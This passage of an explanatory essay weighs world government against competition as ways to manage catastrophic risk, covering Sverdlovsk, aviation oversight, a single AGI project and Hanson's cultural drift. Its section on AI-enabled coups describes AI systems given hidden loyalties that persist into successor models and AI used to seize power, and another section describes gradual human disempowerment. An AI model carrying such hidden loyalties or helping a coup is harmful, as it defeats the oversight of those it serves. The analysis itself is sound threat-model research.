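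Tabarrok, who argues for rapid invention, thinks a world government would also have the wrong incentives. It would have to stay in power to prevent disasters for centuries, which would give it reason to crush dissent and blame unpopular groups for its failures. It would also have reason to block harmless inventions, because new industries create rich people who want political influence, as merchants did in feudal Europe. And it would want powerful technologies for itself. Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to deter anyone from breaking away, and his panopticon uses AI to watch everybody. The institution would then be developing some of the technologies it was supposed to guard against.

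Tabarrok adds that governments often have the power to solve a problem and don't use it. Many subsidise fossil fuels and wasteful farming because the people who benefit are organised, while those who pay are scattered. A world government could spread the cost of such favours over billions more people. A critic replied that Bostrom claims only that world government would make some solutions simple, not that it would adopt them. This defends Bostrom's wording but doesn't address Tabarrok's worry about incentives.

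Tabarrok also points out that states have committed the mass killings that came closest to Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. But for most of history only states and armies could kill on that scale, so the record can't show whether states are more dangerous than individuals with equally powerful weapons would be.

A bad world government might also last much longer than a bad national one. Caplan (Econlib, 2005) writes that the main totalitarian regimes ended or softened because they lost a war or because the dictator died and his successors relaxed his rule. A regime could last longer if it chose only loyal successors. But while free countries exist, it has to either let future leaders learn from them or fall behind, and what those leaders see may weaken their faith in the system. A world government would have no such rivals.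 People would also have nowhere to flee, an objection that the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* also makes.

Suppose a government has a 1 per cent chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 2 per cent chance each year of ending. In the long run, people will spend a third of the time under tyranny. If the absence of foreign rivals cuts the annual chance of a tyranny ending to 0.1 per cent, that share rises to 91 per cent.

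Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand, as Econlib (2008) quotes him. In his chapter, he raises the figure to 25 per cent if the world comes under one government, and lowers it to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries doesn't fall. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork. If they are roughly right, a world government would have to prevent much other risk to be worthwhile. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours notes in *Risks of stable totalitarianism* that no totalitarian state has ever come close to global control, but sees some chance that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make lasting control possible.

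### Temporary or limited control

Tabarrok's critic replied that strong control need not last forever. The danger may be unusually high for only a few decades, in which case governments could monitor particular activities closely during that time and relax afterwards. The critic argued only that supporting stricter control doesn't commit anyone to a permanent world state, not that temporary control would work.

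Emergency powers are a discouraging precedent. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments respond to a threat by increasing their authority and then keep the new powers. They cite a study of natural disasters which found more deaths where the executive had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This is a correlation, and countries with such powers may differ in other ways. Their other main example is American nuclear policy, which let the president alone launch a nuclear war and gave the armed forces enough secrecy to weaken democratic control.

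An expiry date can help end new powers, though sometimes slowly. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Congress set many of the Act's new surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Congress later made most of them permanent and repeatedly renewed the rest. The last three lapsed in 2020, more than 18 years after the attacks.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how countries could end a treaty restricting the computing power used to train AI. He compares existing agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and finds none that states what must be achieved before the whole treaty ends. For AI he recommends a fixed period of restriction, during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. Countries could leave early in extraordinary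 circumstances, and he suggests four months' notice. He also expects people with an interest in the outcome to try to manipulate the conditions for lifting the restrictions. AI companies would push to meet them on paper, and others might try to keep the restrictions after the danger had passed.

Control limited to a few activities is easier to defend. Bostrom suggests starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and limiting made-to-order DNA to a few closely monitored companies. Even Tabarrok accepts that moderate international oversight of nuclear weapons and the greatest technological risks could be worthwhile. Smallpox is already controlled this way. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, may keep the virus, and the World Health Organization inspects both. This restricts very few people and leaves the rest of biology alone,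 but it would do little against someone who rebuilt the virus from ordered DNA.

### The Sverdlovsk anthrax release

Inspection matters because a central authority can cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In early April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The laboratory belonged to a secret biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty that bans such weapons, but the treaty had no inspectors. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme who later moved to the United States, wrote that workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust system and that the next shift started the machinery without a replacement.

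The wind carried the spores over the southern part of the city. At least 66 people died, as did sheep and cattle in villages up to 50 kilometres away. Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so the outbreak ended. A contagious agent could have spread through the city while the authorities were still hiding its source.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet government repeated the meat story, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to America to present it to scientists. Some American experts, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. The false account remained official for 13 years, until President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

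Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had secretly kept notes and tissue samples from the autopsies. These showed that the victims had inhaled the spores. Meselson and a team of researchers then visited the city and interviewed families. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), they mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

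The Soviet state had about as much control as a government can have. It owned the laboratory, the hospitals and the newspapers, and it appointed the judges. By Bovens's test, it had almost no accountability to the public, because no parliament, court or journalist in the country could demand the truth. The laboratory's commanders may have had to explain themselves to their superiors, but the superiors also wanted to keep the programme secret. The state also did little to correct the programme, which by Alibek's account expanded in the 1980s.

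### Central rules in civil aviation

Civil aviation is also under tight central control, but its safety record is very good. An airline can't carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a government agency certifies the design, and pilots, mechanics and airports need approval too. In *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from about one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Part of this improvement came from better engines, radar and navigation rather than from regulation.

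Aviation differs from Sverdlovsk mainly because somebody outside the responsible organisation investigates accidents. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the rules, but the separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. The board publishes its findings and can criticise the FAA, which must respond to its recommendations. Pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA, and they usually avoid a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. In Sverdlovsk, anyone who told outsiders about a missing filter would have been revealing a state secret.

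Aviation also has many national regulators, so others could act when the FAA failed. The FAA had let Boeing do much of the safety assessment of its own 737 MAX, including software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. China grounded the aircraft the day after the second crash. The FAA did so two days after China, and many other countries had acted by then. Congress then questioned Boeing and the FAA, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge.

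Aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, which are public, usually kill no more than a few hundred people, and leave wreckage that investigators can study. A regulator of engineered pathogens couldn't wait for that kind of evidence. It would have to learn from near misses, and it could do that only if laboratory staff could report them safely.

### Political fragmentation in Europe

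In the long run, rival governments may also protect people with new ideas. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues in *A Culture of Growth* (2016) that Europe's political divisions helped it industrialise. A ruler who persecuted a thinker could lose him to a neighbour. Thomas Hobbes wrote *Leviathan* in Paris during the English Civil War, then returned to England after the book offended people in France. Scholars also wrote to one another and published across borders, so a discovery in one small state could reach readers throughout Europe.

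In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited because nobody managed to rebuild the Roman Empire. Columbus could take his plan to Spain after Portugal turned it down. In China, the Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, and no rival Chinese court could continue them.

Fragmentation alone doesn't explain Europe's growth. India was also divided after the Mughal Empire declined, and it didn't industrialise first. China produced printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Many of its most inventive periods came under large states, though the Song dynasty had powerful rivals to the north. Mokyr treats political division as only one condition, working alongside the shared market for ideas.

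Division also brought almost constant war among Europe's great powers in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. The Thirty Years' War, from 1618 to 1648, killed perhaps 15 to 35 per cent of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Competition between states improved guns and warships, which Europeans then used to conquer people on other continents, so many of the people harmed by Europe's rivalry had no share in its benefits. But a single empire didn't guarantee peace, since the Taiping Rebellion killed at least 20 million people in nineteenth-century China.

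Europe could recover from its wars because muskets and cannon couldn't destroy the whole continent. Rival states with nuclear or biological weapons might give a persecuted inventor the same freedom to leave, but a war between them could do far more damage. The historical case therefore supports keeping several governments that people can move between much more strongly than it supports letting each develop any weapon it likes.

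### One project for advanced AI

Governments now face the same choice over whether to merge the companies developing the most advanced AI into one project. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between companies and the governments of the United States and its allies. He thinks it could be more legitimate, safer and less open to misuse than a project run by one large company or one state. The partnership would train the most powerful models at a few heavily guarded sites. Allied countries would join to get access to scarce AI chips, and an international agency would inspect compliance, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Belfield says the scheme makes sense only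 if advanced AI continues to need enormous, visible data centres that few organisations can afford. If cheaper methods spread, one project could no longer contain the technology.

Supporters also expect a single project to be better at keeping secrets and slowing down. Without state help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign government from stealing a model's weights. A company that pauses for safety tests risks losing customers to a competitor, whereas a single project would have no domestic competitors.

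A single American project would still have foreign competitors. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so an American project that paused for a year could lose its lead. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), point out that merging the companies might alarm China into moving faster. They tentatively oppose centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power.

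Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, doesn't take a side, but warns that a careless government project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does. She recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to block the training of a new model. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. Anyone could raise a safety concern through a protected channel, and the leadership would have to resolve it. A separate team would estimate the risks, so that the people managing them didn't judge their own success.

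In Bovens's terms, the board would be a forum with the power to impose consequences. This would make the project much more accountable than Compound 19 was, as long as the board received honest information and the president couldn't replace its members at will. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check either condition.

### AI-enabled coups

Seizing power has always required other people's help. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take over the government, but soldiers and special forces did not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the work of soldiers and officials who might refuse.

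They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would survive as the systems trained their successors or entered the armed forces. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a coup, hack its opponents' computers or design weapons. One central project makes the third route easier, because no equally capable AI exists outside it.

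Dividing AI development among separate companies does not remove the danger, because any company's leader might misuse its systems and one company could pull well ahead of the rest. But if several developers have similar capabilities, a government can buy from more than one and use one company's AI to check another's for hidden loyalties. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want developers to build AI systems that refuse to help with a coup, and want independent auditors to test whether the systems do refuse.

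*The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that a US president could gain lasting control during a rapid advance in AI through mostly legal decisions. Courts often defer to the president on national security and take a long time to decide, so a ruling might come too late to reverse the result. Officials would also have less reason to refuse an order that looked lawful. This is a forecast about technology that doesn't exist yet, and past presidents have lost court cases and elections. Still, any plan that relies on courts and Congress to supervise a central project has a weakness, because both would need to know what the project was doing, and have the power to stop it, before its leaders could act.

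Measures against theft can make oversight of a central AI project harder. Keeping the model's weights at one guarded site, with access for only a few people, protects them from foreign spies but also reduces the number of people who could notice the project's leaders misusing them. Congress and the courts would therefore need technical staff with their own access to the project, and each person with access would give spies another target.

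## What competition and cultural drift do when nobody steers

A world with no central authority avoids the danger of a ruler nobody can remove, but nobody can choose its overall direction either. Practices spread when the groups that follow them grow or win, and disappear when those groups shrink or lose. Guive Assadi has examined the possibility that this selection is so strong that people have to adopt whatever wins, even if they dislike the result. The economist Robin Hanson thinks selection among cultures has become too weak to remove harmful norms.

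### Futures that almost no one would choose

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls a future evolutionary if competition makes it differ greatly and persistently from what the dominant actors would have chosen if they could. Such a future need not be bad. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody does not count, and neither does competition that people set up on purpose, as when politicians compete for votes.

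His main historical case is farming. A given area of land feeds more farmers than hunter-gatherers, so farming societies had larger populations and tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably have refused the change if anyone could have offered them a choice. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody decided on it. He treats this account as a plausible reading of the evidence. Farming also eventually led to cities, writing and medicine, so people today may be glad it happened.

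Competition could settle the distant future in two ways. If technology stops advancing, the practices that work best with the technology available then could stay dominant indefinitely, because no new invention would displace them. Competition could also change what people value, so that by the time anyone could choose a direction, they would no longer want what people want now. Assadi imagines digital minds that employers can copy and modify. If employers keep copying the hardest workers, the minds might gradually lose every interest that doesn't help them work. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, they lose consciousness. Assadi admits that such scenarios are highly speculative.

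The political scientist Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competitive pressure will permanently and drastically reduce how good the future can be. Assadi thinks value erosion could be as serious as extinction, even if life remained pleasant, because the best possible future may be many times better than a good one. Some good things help their owners compete, but it is unlikely that all of them do. Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be.

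Modern societies keep many inefficient practices, which seems to count against Assadi's argument. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it would probably make them more competitive. Old constitutions and religions survive even though more efficient arrangements are possible. But Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. First, people in rich countries can keep inefficient practices because they live far above subsistence. If growth reaches a physical limit and populations keep rising, their descendants may not be able to. Second, technology now changes too quickly for competition to eliminate inefficient practices. An army that is badly organised for today's weapons, for example, may get new weapons before it loses. If change slowed, rivals would have time to eliminate such inefficiency.

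### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi identifies three conditions, any of which might let people choose their future:

- A world government could ban a practice that gives its users an advantage but that people don't want.
- Independent actors could coordinate without a government. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, drew lots for fishing spots and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the rules themselves. States have done something similar with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer.
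- Defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could safely ignore its competitors. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers there from farming societies.

None of these is easy to count on. No state has ever ruled the whole world. Even if one did so for a million years and then broke up, competition would still shape most of the time that Earth can support life. A world government could also make bad rule permanent. A defensive advantage would help only people willing to give up some consumption now to protect a distant future.

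States often fail to coordinate because they hide their strength and can't guarantee that they will keep their agreements later. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, so they give it 60 per cent of the disputed land. The first country is now stronger and can demand the rest. Assadi discusses remedies such as treaties that require each side to deposit money it will lose if it cheats, or robots that former enemies build together to enforce an agreement. But one side can hide a flaw in a jointly built machine. In 2015 a programming contest asked entrants to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that appeared to work correctly but secretly approved fakes. The winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material.

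If people can avoid an evolutionary future only through one of these conditions, then its probability has a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

If someone gives each condition a 50 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones have failed, they must put the probability of an evolutionary future at 12.5 per cent or more. To get below 1 per cent, they would need to give each condition a chance of about 80 per cent. These figures assume that humanity doesn't go extinct first, and a 20 per cent chance of extinction would reduce the 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent. Assadi uses the formula to show how confident someone would have to be to dismiss the possibility, and doesn't recommend any particular numbers. The true probability could be well above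 the bound, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition.

### How the number of competitors affects safety

Competition can also produce an unwanted result within a few years. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a level of care, s, between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so its speed is its skill minus its care. The fastest team wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

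A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

s = μ/(n × e), or 1 if that comes to more than 1

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1.

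| Teams | Enmity of 0.5 | Enmity of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% |

A team's care makes a difference only if that team wins. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less reason to be careful. Cutting a corner still improves its chance of winning by as much as before. Every team ends up taking risks that all of them would be better off without. Enmity between teams has as much effect as the number of teams, so four teams are as safe as two teams with twice the enmity.

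Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information can increase the danger. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own skill, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. If teams know their own skill and enmity is below about 0.14, adding a third team makes the race slightly safer, because it raises the likely skill of the winner, and a skilled team can take more care and still win.

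The model leaves out regulators, customers and warning signs that might slow everyone down. It also assumes that one team wins outright and that one mistake ruins everybody. It fits a race towards a single dangerous invention much better than ordinary commercial competition, in which a careless firm mostly damages itself and its customers.

### Institutions that need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower process that needs no race to a single invention. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well partly because these institutions couldn't work without people. People influence them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply by being necessary. A customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the customer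 has earned some money.

In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If AI did most work better and more cheaply, wages would shrink, and most people would have less money with which to influence what companies make. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens. All this could happen even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

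Kulveit and his co-authors expect competition to push companies to hand work and decisions to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose to one that lets AI decide faster. AI systems can be copied and work without rest, while human workers need years of training, and employing them means paying payroll taxes and following safety rules. Young people who expect machines to take over a profession may also stop training for it, which gives employers even more reason to use machines. Governments could try to protect workers, but the companies that profit from replacing them would have more money to influence laws and public opinion.

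In the milder outcome, people stay comfortable and may even get richer, but they lose their say over what the economy is for. In the worse one, AI systems bid up the price of land and energy until many people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become irreversible and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

One objection is that people can have power without working. Shareholders and pensioners do well in many countries without working. If people owned AI systems that obeyed them, the owners could continue to direct the economy. However, many people own very little, and property is only as secure as the state that protects it. Pensioners also live among workers who have a reason to defend pensions because they expect to retire.

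History also gives mixed support to the idea that institutions serve the people they need. Plantation owners depended completely on the people they enslaved. After the Black Death made labour scarce in the fourteenth century, wages rose in much of western Europe, but lords in much of eastern Europe later tightened serfdom. Being needed evidently isn't enough without rights or some way to bargain. Rights might in turn protect people who are no longer needed. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one even though the state came to depend less on taxing wages. Many other oil states are dictatorships, so it may matter whether a country develops its institutions before it becomes wealthy.

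Critics also doubt the speed of the change. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for treating AI as a normal technology, expect it to take decades to spread through the economy and expect many people's jobs to consist of controlling it. Earlier machines replaced weavers and clerks without lowering labour's share of income for long. Kulveit and his co-authors reply that those machines did narrow tasks and left people the more complex work, while AI might do nearly all cognitive work. Slow change would give voters time to respond while they still had influence, but they may see no reason to if the economy is booming and most people are comfortable.

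### What AI companies did under pressure in 2026

There is some direct evidence that companies feel this kind of pressure. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adopted a safety policy that, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, committed it to stop developing and deploying more dangerous models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

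Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused and the others didn't, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever happens from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter measures only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

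Besides pressure from rivals, Anthropic (2026) cites three other reasons in its announcement. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be impossible for any company to meet the highest security requirements alone. The company also had a commercial interest in continuing, and blaming competitors is a convenient explanation. Its policy states that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while less careful developers went ahead, had not yet arisen. The episode is therefore good evidence that a leading developer won't accept binding limits that its rivals don't share, but it doesn't show that competition forced the decision.

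Competition had earlier helped to spread precautions. Within a few months of the 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones. Anthropic had hoped for such a "race to the top", and says the policy also pushed it to build better filters against requests about biological and chemical weapons. It could take on the burden of those filters even if its competitors did not. Companies may readily copy precautions that burden them little and still refuse to take more burdensome ones alone.

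In July 2026, AI industry employees asked for a slower pace in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed itself only to the first of these. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed with the appeal and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

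On 29 September six technology companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The Associated Press reported that President Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI paused some training that month after an incident with its own systems. Letting in evaluators slows a company only a little, so one company can promise it alone. Coordinating the pace of development would relieve more of the pressure in the race model, but it works only if rivals also agree.

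### Hanson's case that selection is too weak

Hanson accepts that competition works well for machines and business methods, but he worries about shared norms about when to marry, how many children to have and how long to stay in school. In *Our Big Oops*, he argues that humanity owes its success to cultural evolution. People copy one another's habits, and cultures with useful habits replace cultures with harmful ones, even if nobody understands why the habits work.

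He compares this process to driving. A car stays on the road only if the driver can see and react quickly enough for its speed and for the bends ahead. In the same way, a culture stays adapted only if there is enough variety among cultures and enough selection between them to keep up with changes in their surroundings and in their own norms. Hanson thinks all of these conditions have become worse over the past 300 years:

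| | About 300 years ago | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures | A few hundred national cultures, which have merged under a single global elite culture |
| Selection | War, famine and disease often struck, and neighbours replaced a failing culture | Cultures hardly ever die, and differences in birth rates are the main pressure left |
| Surroundings | World population doubled about every thousand years | The world economy doubles in less than twenty years |
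| Norms | Peasants were reluctant to change them | People admire activists who change them, mostly for reasons unrelated to survival |

Hanson thinks the result is cultural drift. Some norms change at random, away from what used to work. Others change in a predictable direction, because farming societies had pressured people to give up habits that suited their forager ancestors. As that pressure eases, people return to more leisure, travel and promiscuity, and to less religion, war and self-control.

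Technology and business practices avoid the problem because people can vary them one at a time. A bakery can buy a new oven without persuading the rest of the country. If the oven is bad, the bakery loses money and others don't copy it. A couple who want six children in a society built around small families can't change the housing, the school costs or the neighbours' opinions by themselves. Hanson compares shared norms like these to the traits that define a species, rather than those that vary within it. *Trying to understand Hanson’s Cultural Drift argument*, which summarises a talk he gave in 2024, presents this comparison as the first step of his case. He holds that evolution between species matters more for adaptation than evolution within them, and that the same is true of cultures.

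### The evidence on fertility

Hanson thinks cultural drift is most plausible for fertility, which is sensible because a group needs children to last, whatever else it values. Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself. South Korea had 0.72 in 2023. At that rate, each generation would be about a third as large as the one before. If current trends continue, Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop.

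He expects small, insular religious groups with many children, such as the Amish and the Haredim, to take over after that. They have been doubling about every twenty years, as he says the early Christians did for three centuries in the Roman Empire. There are about 400,000 Amish today, and fifteen more doublings over 300 years would bring them to about 13 billion. The projection assumes that they keep their birth rate and that most of their children stay, even when there are few outsiders left to keep apart from.

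Low fertility also has more ordinary explanations. Contraception lets people have only the children they want, fewer children die young, and women have more opportunities outside the home. These explanations don't rule out drift, since a culture that failed to adjust to contraception would still be shrinking. But they suggest that a government might raise birth rates with specific measures, without changing the rest of the culture. Hanson's other examples (including more mental illness, too much regulation, and too much spending on education and medicine) are weaker. People disagree about whether some of these are faults, and none threatens a group's survival as directly as low fertility does.

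If these groups did take over, selection would still be working, only slowly. But Hanson expects the winners would eventually build their own rich, peaceful and uniform world and begin to drift too. He tells people who don't care whether their way of life is adaptive that anything they want their descendants to achieve depends on there being descendants.

A reader of another of Hanson's posts, *The End of Culture*, disputes that variety has fallen, arguing that cable television and social media have split a once-shared culture into bubbles with different facts and heroes. This describes the media fairly, but the bubbles may not supply the variety Hanson wants. People in different online bubbles often attend the same schools, obey the same laws and have similarly small families. Norms that are bad for a bubble's members also rarely make it disappear, and it may grow because its posts hold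 people's attention.

### A worked example with the Price equation

Biologists and anthropologists use mathematics to study how individual learning adds up in a whole population, and McElreath and Henrich describe the often counter-intuitive results of such models. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes that happen while a trait passes on. For cultures it can take this form:

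Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

Here z is how adaptive a culture is, and w is how many people carry it on in the next generation. A bar over a letter means an average. The first term is positive if better-adapted cultures leave more followers. The second term is the average change in z as each culture passes to the next generation, weighted by how many followers the culture leaves.

Suppose a culture's relative growth rises in a straight line with its adaptiveness, with slope β. Let V be the variance in adaptiveness among cultures and L the average loss in transmission. The equation becomes

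change per generation = β × V − L

The following numbers are invented. The strength of selection, β, is 0.1, and the loss, L, is 0.2.

| Variance among cultures | Gain from selection | Loss in transmission | Change per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

In the second row, selection is as strong as before and people pass on their culture just as faithfully, but cultures now get worse. The only change is that the variance has fallen from 4 to 1, so the typical difference from the average has fallen from 2 to 1. Merging cultures until they differ half as much is enough to turn improvement into decline. The two effects balance at a variance of 2. Weaker selection can do similar damage. At a variance of 4, halving β to 0.05 stops all improvement.

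The example also shows why business methods can keep improving. Firms open and close within a few years, so a method may go through five rounds of selection in one human generation. At a gain of 0.2 per round, it would improve by 1.0 in the time a shared norm went through only one round.

Nobody has measured these quantities for real cultures, and there is no agreed scale for adaptiveness. The equation is true by definition, so it can't show that modern norms are getting worse. To show that, Hanson has to establish that the loss in transmission is real and larger than the gain from whatever selection is left.

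### Drift or moral learning

Some critics think the transmission term may be positive, because people can improve their norms by arguing about them. They cite the end of racial segregation in the United States and women's entry into paid work. Reformers gave reasons for these changes, and later generations overwhelmingly accepted them. If such learning turned the loss of 0.2 into a gain of 0.2, adaptiveness would rise by 0.3 per generation even at a variance of 1.

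However, Hanson measures norms by whether they help a group last, while these critics mostly measure them by whether they are right. A norm can be right and still reduce a group's numbers. So someone who is sure that equality for women is moral progress may also have reason to worry about drift, if the societies that practise it are shrinking and groups that reject it are growing. Those societies might find ways to have more children while keeping that equality, which wouldn't require them to give up deliberate reform.

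Hanson argues that people who fear AI with strange values should be nearly as afraid of their own descendants. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries, and he expects them to keep changing even without AI, mostly for reasons other than careful thought. He suspects that people who fear AIs treat them as outsiders out of prejudice.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies in his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* that Hanson may exaggerate how far values have changed, but he grants the claim for the sake of argument. If human values will drift until people create a world that is worthless by today's standards, anyone who cares about the future has a reason to exert more control over it. Hanson's premise, if true, makes human drift look as dangerous as misaligned AI rather than making AI look safe.

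Hanson asks whether people today aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on them. Carlsmith thinks this is a poor test because almost everyone is glad of whatever process gave them their own values. Beings who wanted to fill the universe with suffering would also be glad that nobody had stopped them from existing. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would have been glad after full reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have been mistaken by his own standards to prevent its abolition. But Hanson denies that reason had much to do with the change in values. On his account, the Greeks might have been horrified by modern values even after reflection, so it is hard to see why their example should reassure anyone about the future.

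Carlsmith wants to leave room for moral progress that people would endorse after thinking it through, rather than fix today's opinions forever. He still feels uneasy about shaping the values of people who don't yet exist. His argument gives a reason to want some control, but it doesn't show that anybody could exercise it well.

### Whether deliberate choice is growing

Hanson has been doubtful about that as well. In *Humanity Can’t Steer Its Future Much*, he compares humanity to a swimmer in a wide, fast river who can't reach most of the places ahead and would be sensible to pick out the few within reach. People's ability to coordinate is limited, and it gets worse over larger areas and longer times. Bored Reading (2025), a site that collects links to blogs, summarises another of his posts in one line as saying that most solutions to drift would give humanity little conscious collective control.

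In *The End of Culture*, he nevertheless concludes that deliberate steering is the most promising remedy. The alternatives are to collapse civilisation back to the harsh conditions of earlier centuries or to split it into many isolated groups, and he considers both terrible or infeasible. Steering would require people to learn how to manage culture, perhaps starting with companies. They would also need more competent governments and values that put more weight on adaptation. He suggests setting up markets that predict how well small groups will do in the long run, and rewarding or dismissing their leaders as the predictions rise or fall. He also suggests letting capitalism run far more of life, including government and fertility, though he concedes that most people hate this idea. It would also make profit the basis for decisions that many people want to keep away from competition.

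The essay *On the emergence of history's reins* gives a more hopeful account of the forces behind history. Physics produced life, and life produced culture, without any foresight. Humans are the first to look ahead and aim for a result, as they did when they eradicated smallpox. But most large outcomes still come from forces that nobody chose. For example, many people like cheap meat, and markets supplied it through factory farms that many of the same people find repugnant.

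The essay defines a "Choice Transition" as a shift after which deliberate choice would determine which new forces could shape the world. It would happen once a person or coalition had enough power, could foresee the effects of new forces, cared about the long term and could act in a coordinated way. The chooser could be a dictator or a large number of people with different aims who had become good at avoiding results that none of them wanted. A well-informed liberal democracy would qualify. The essay tentatively concludes that such a transition is very likely at some point and that, once complete, it would probably never be reversed.

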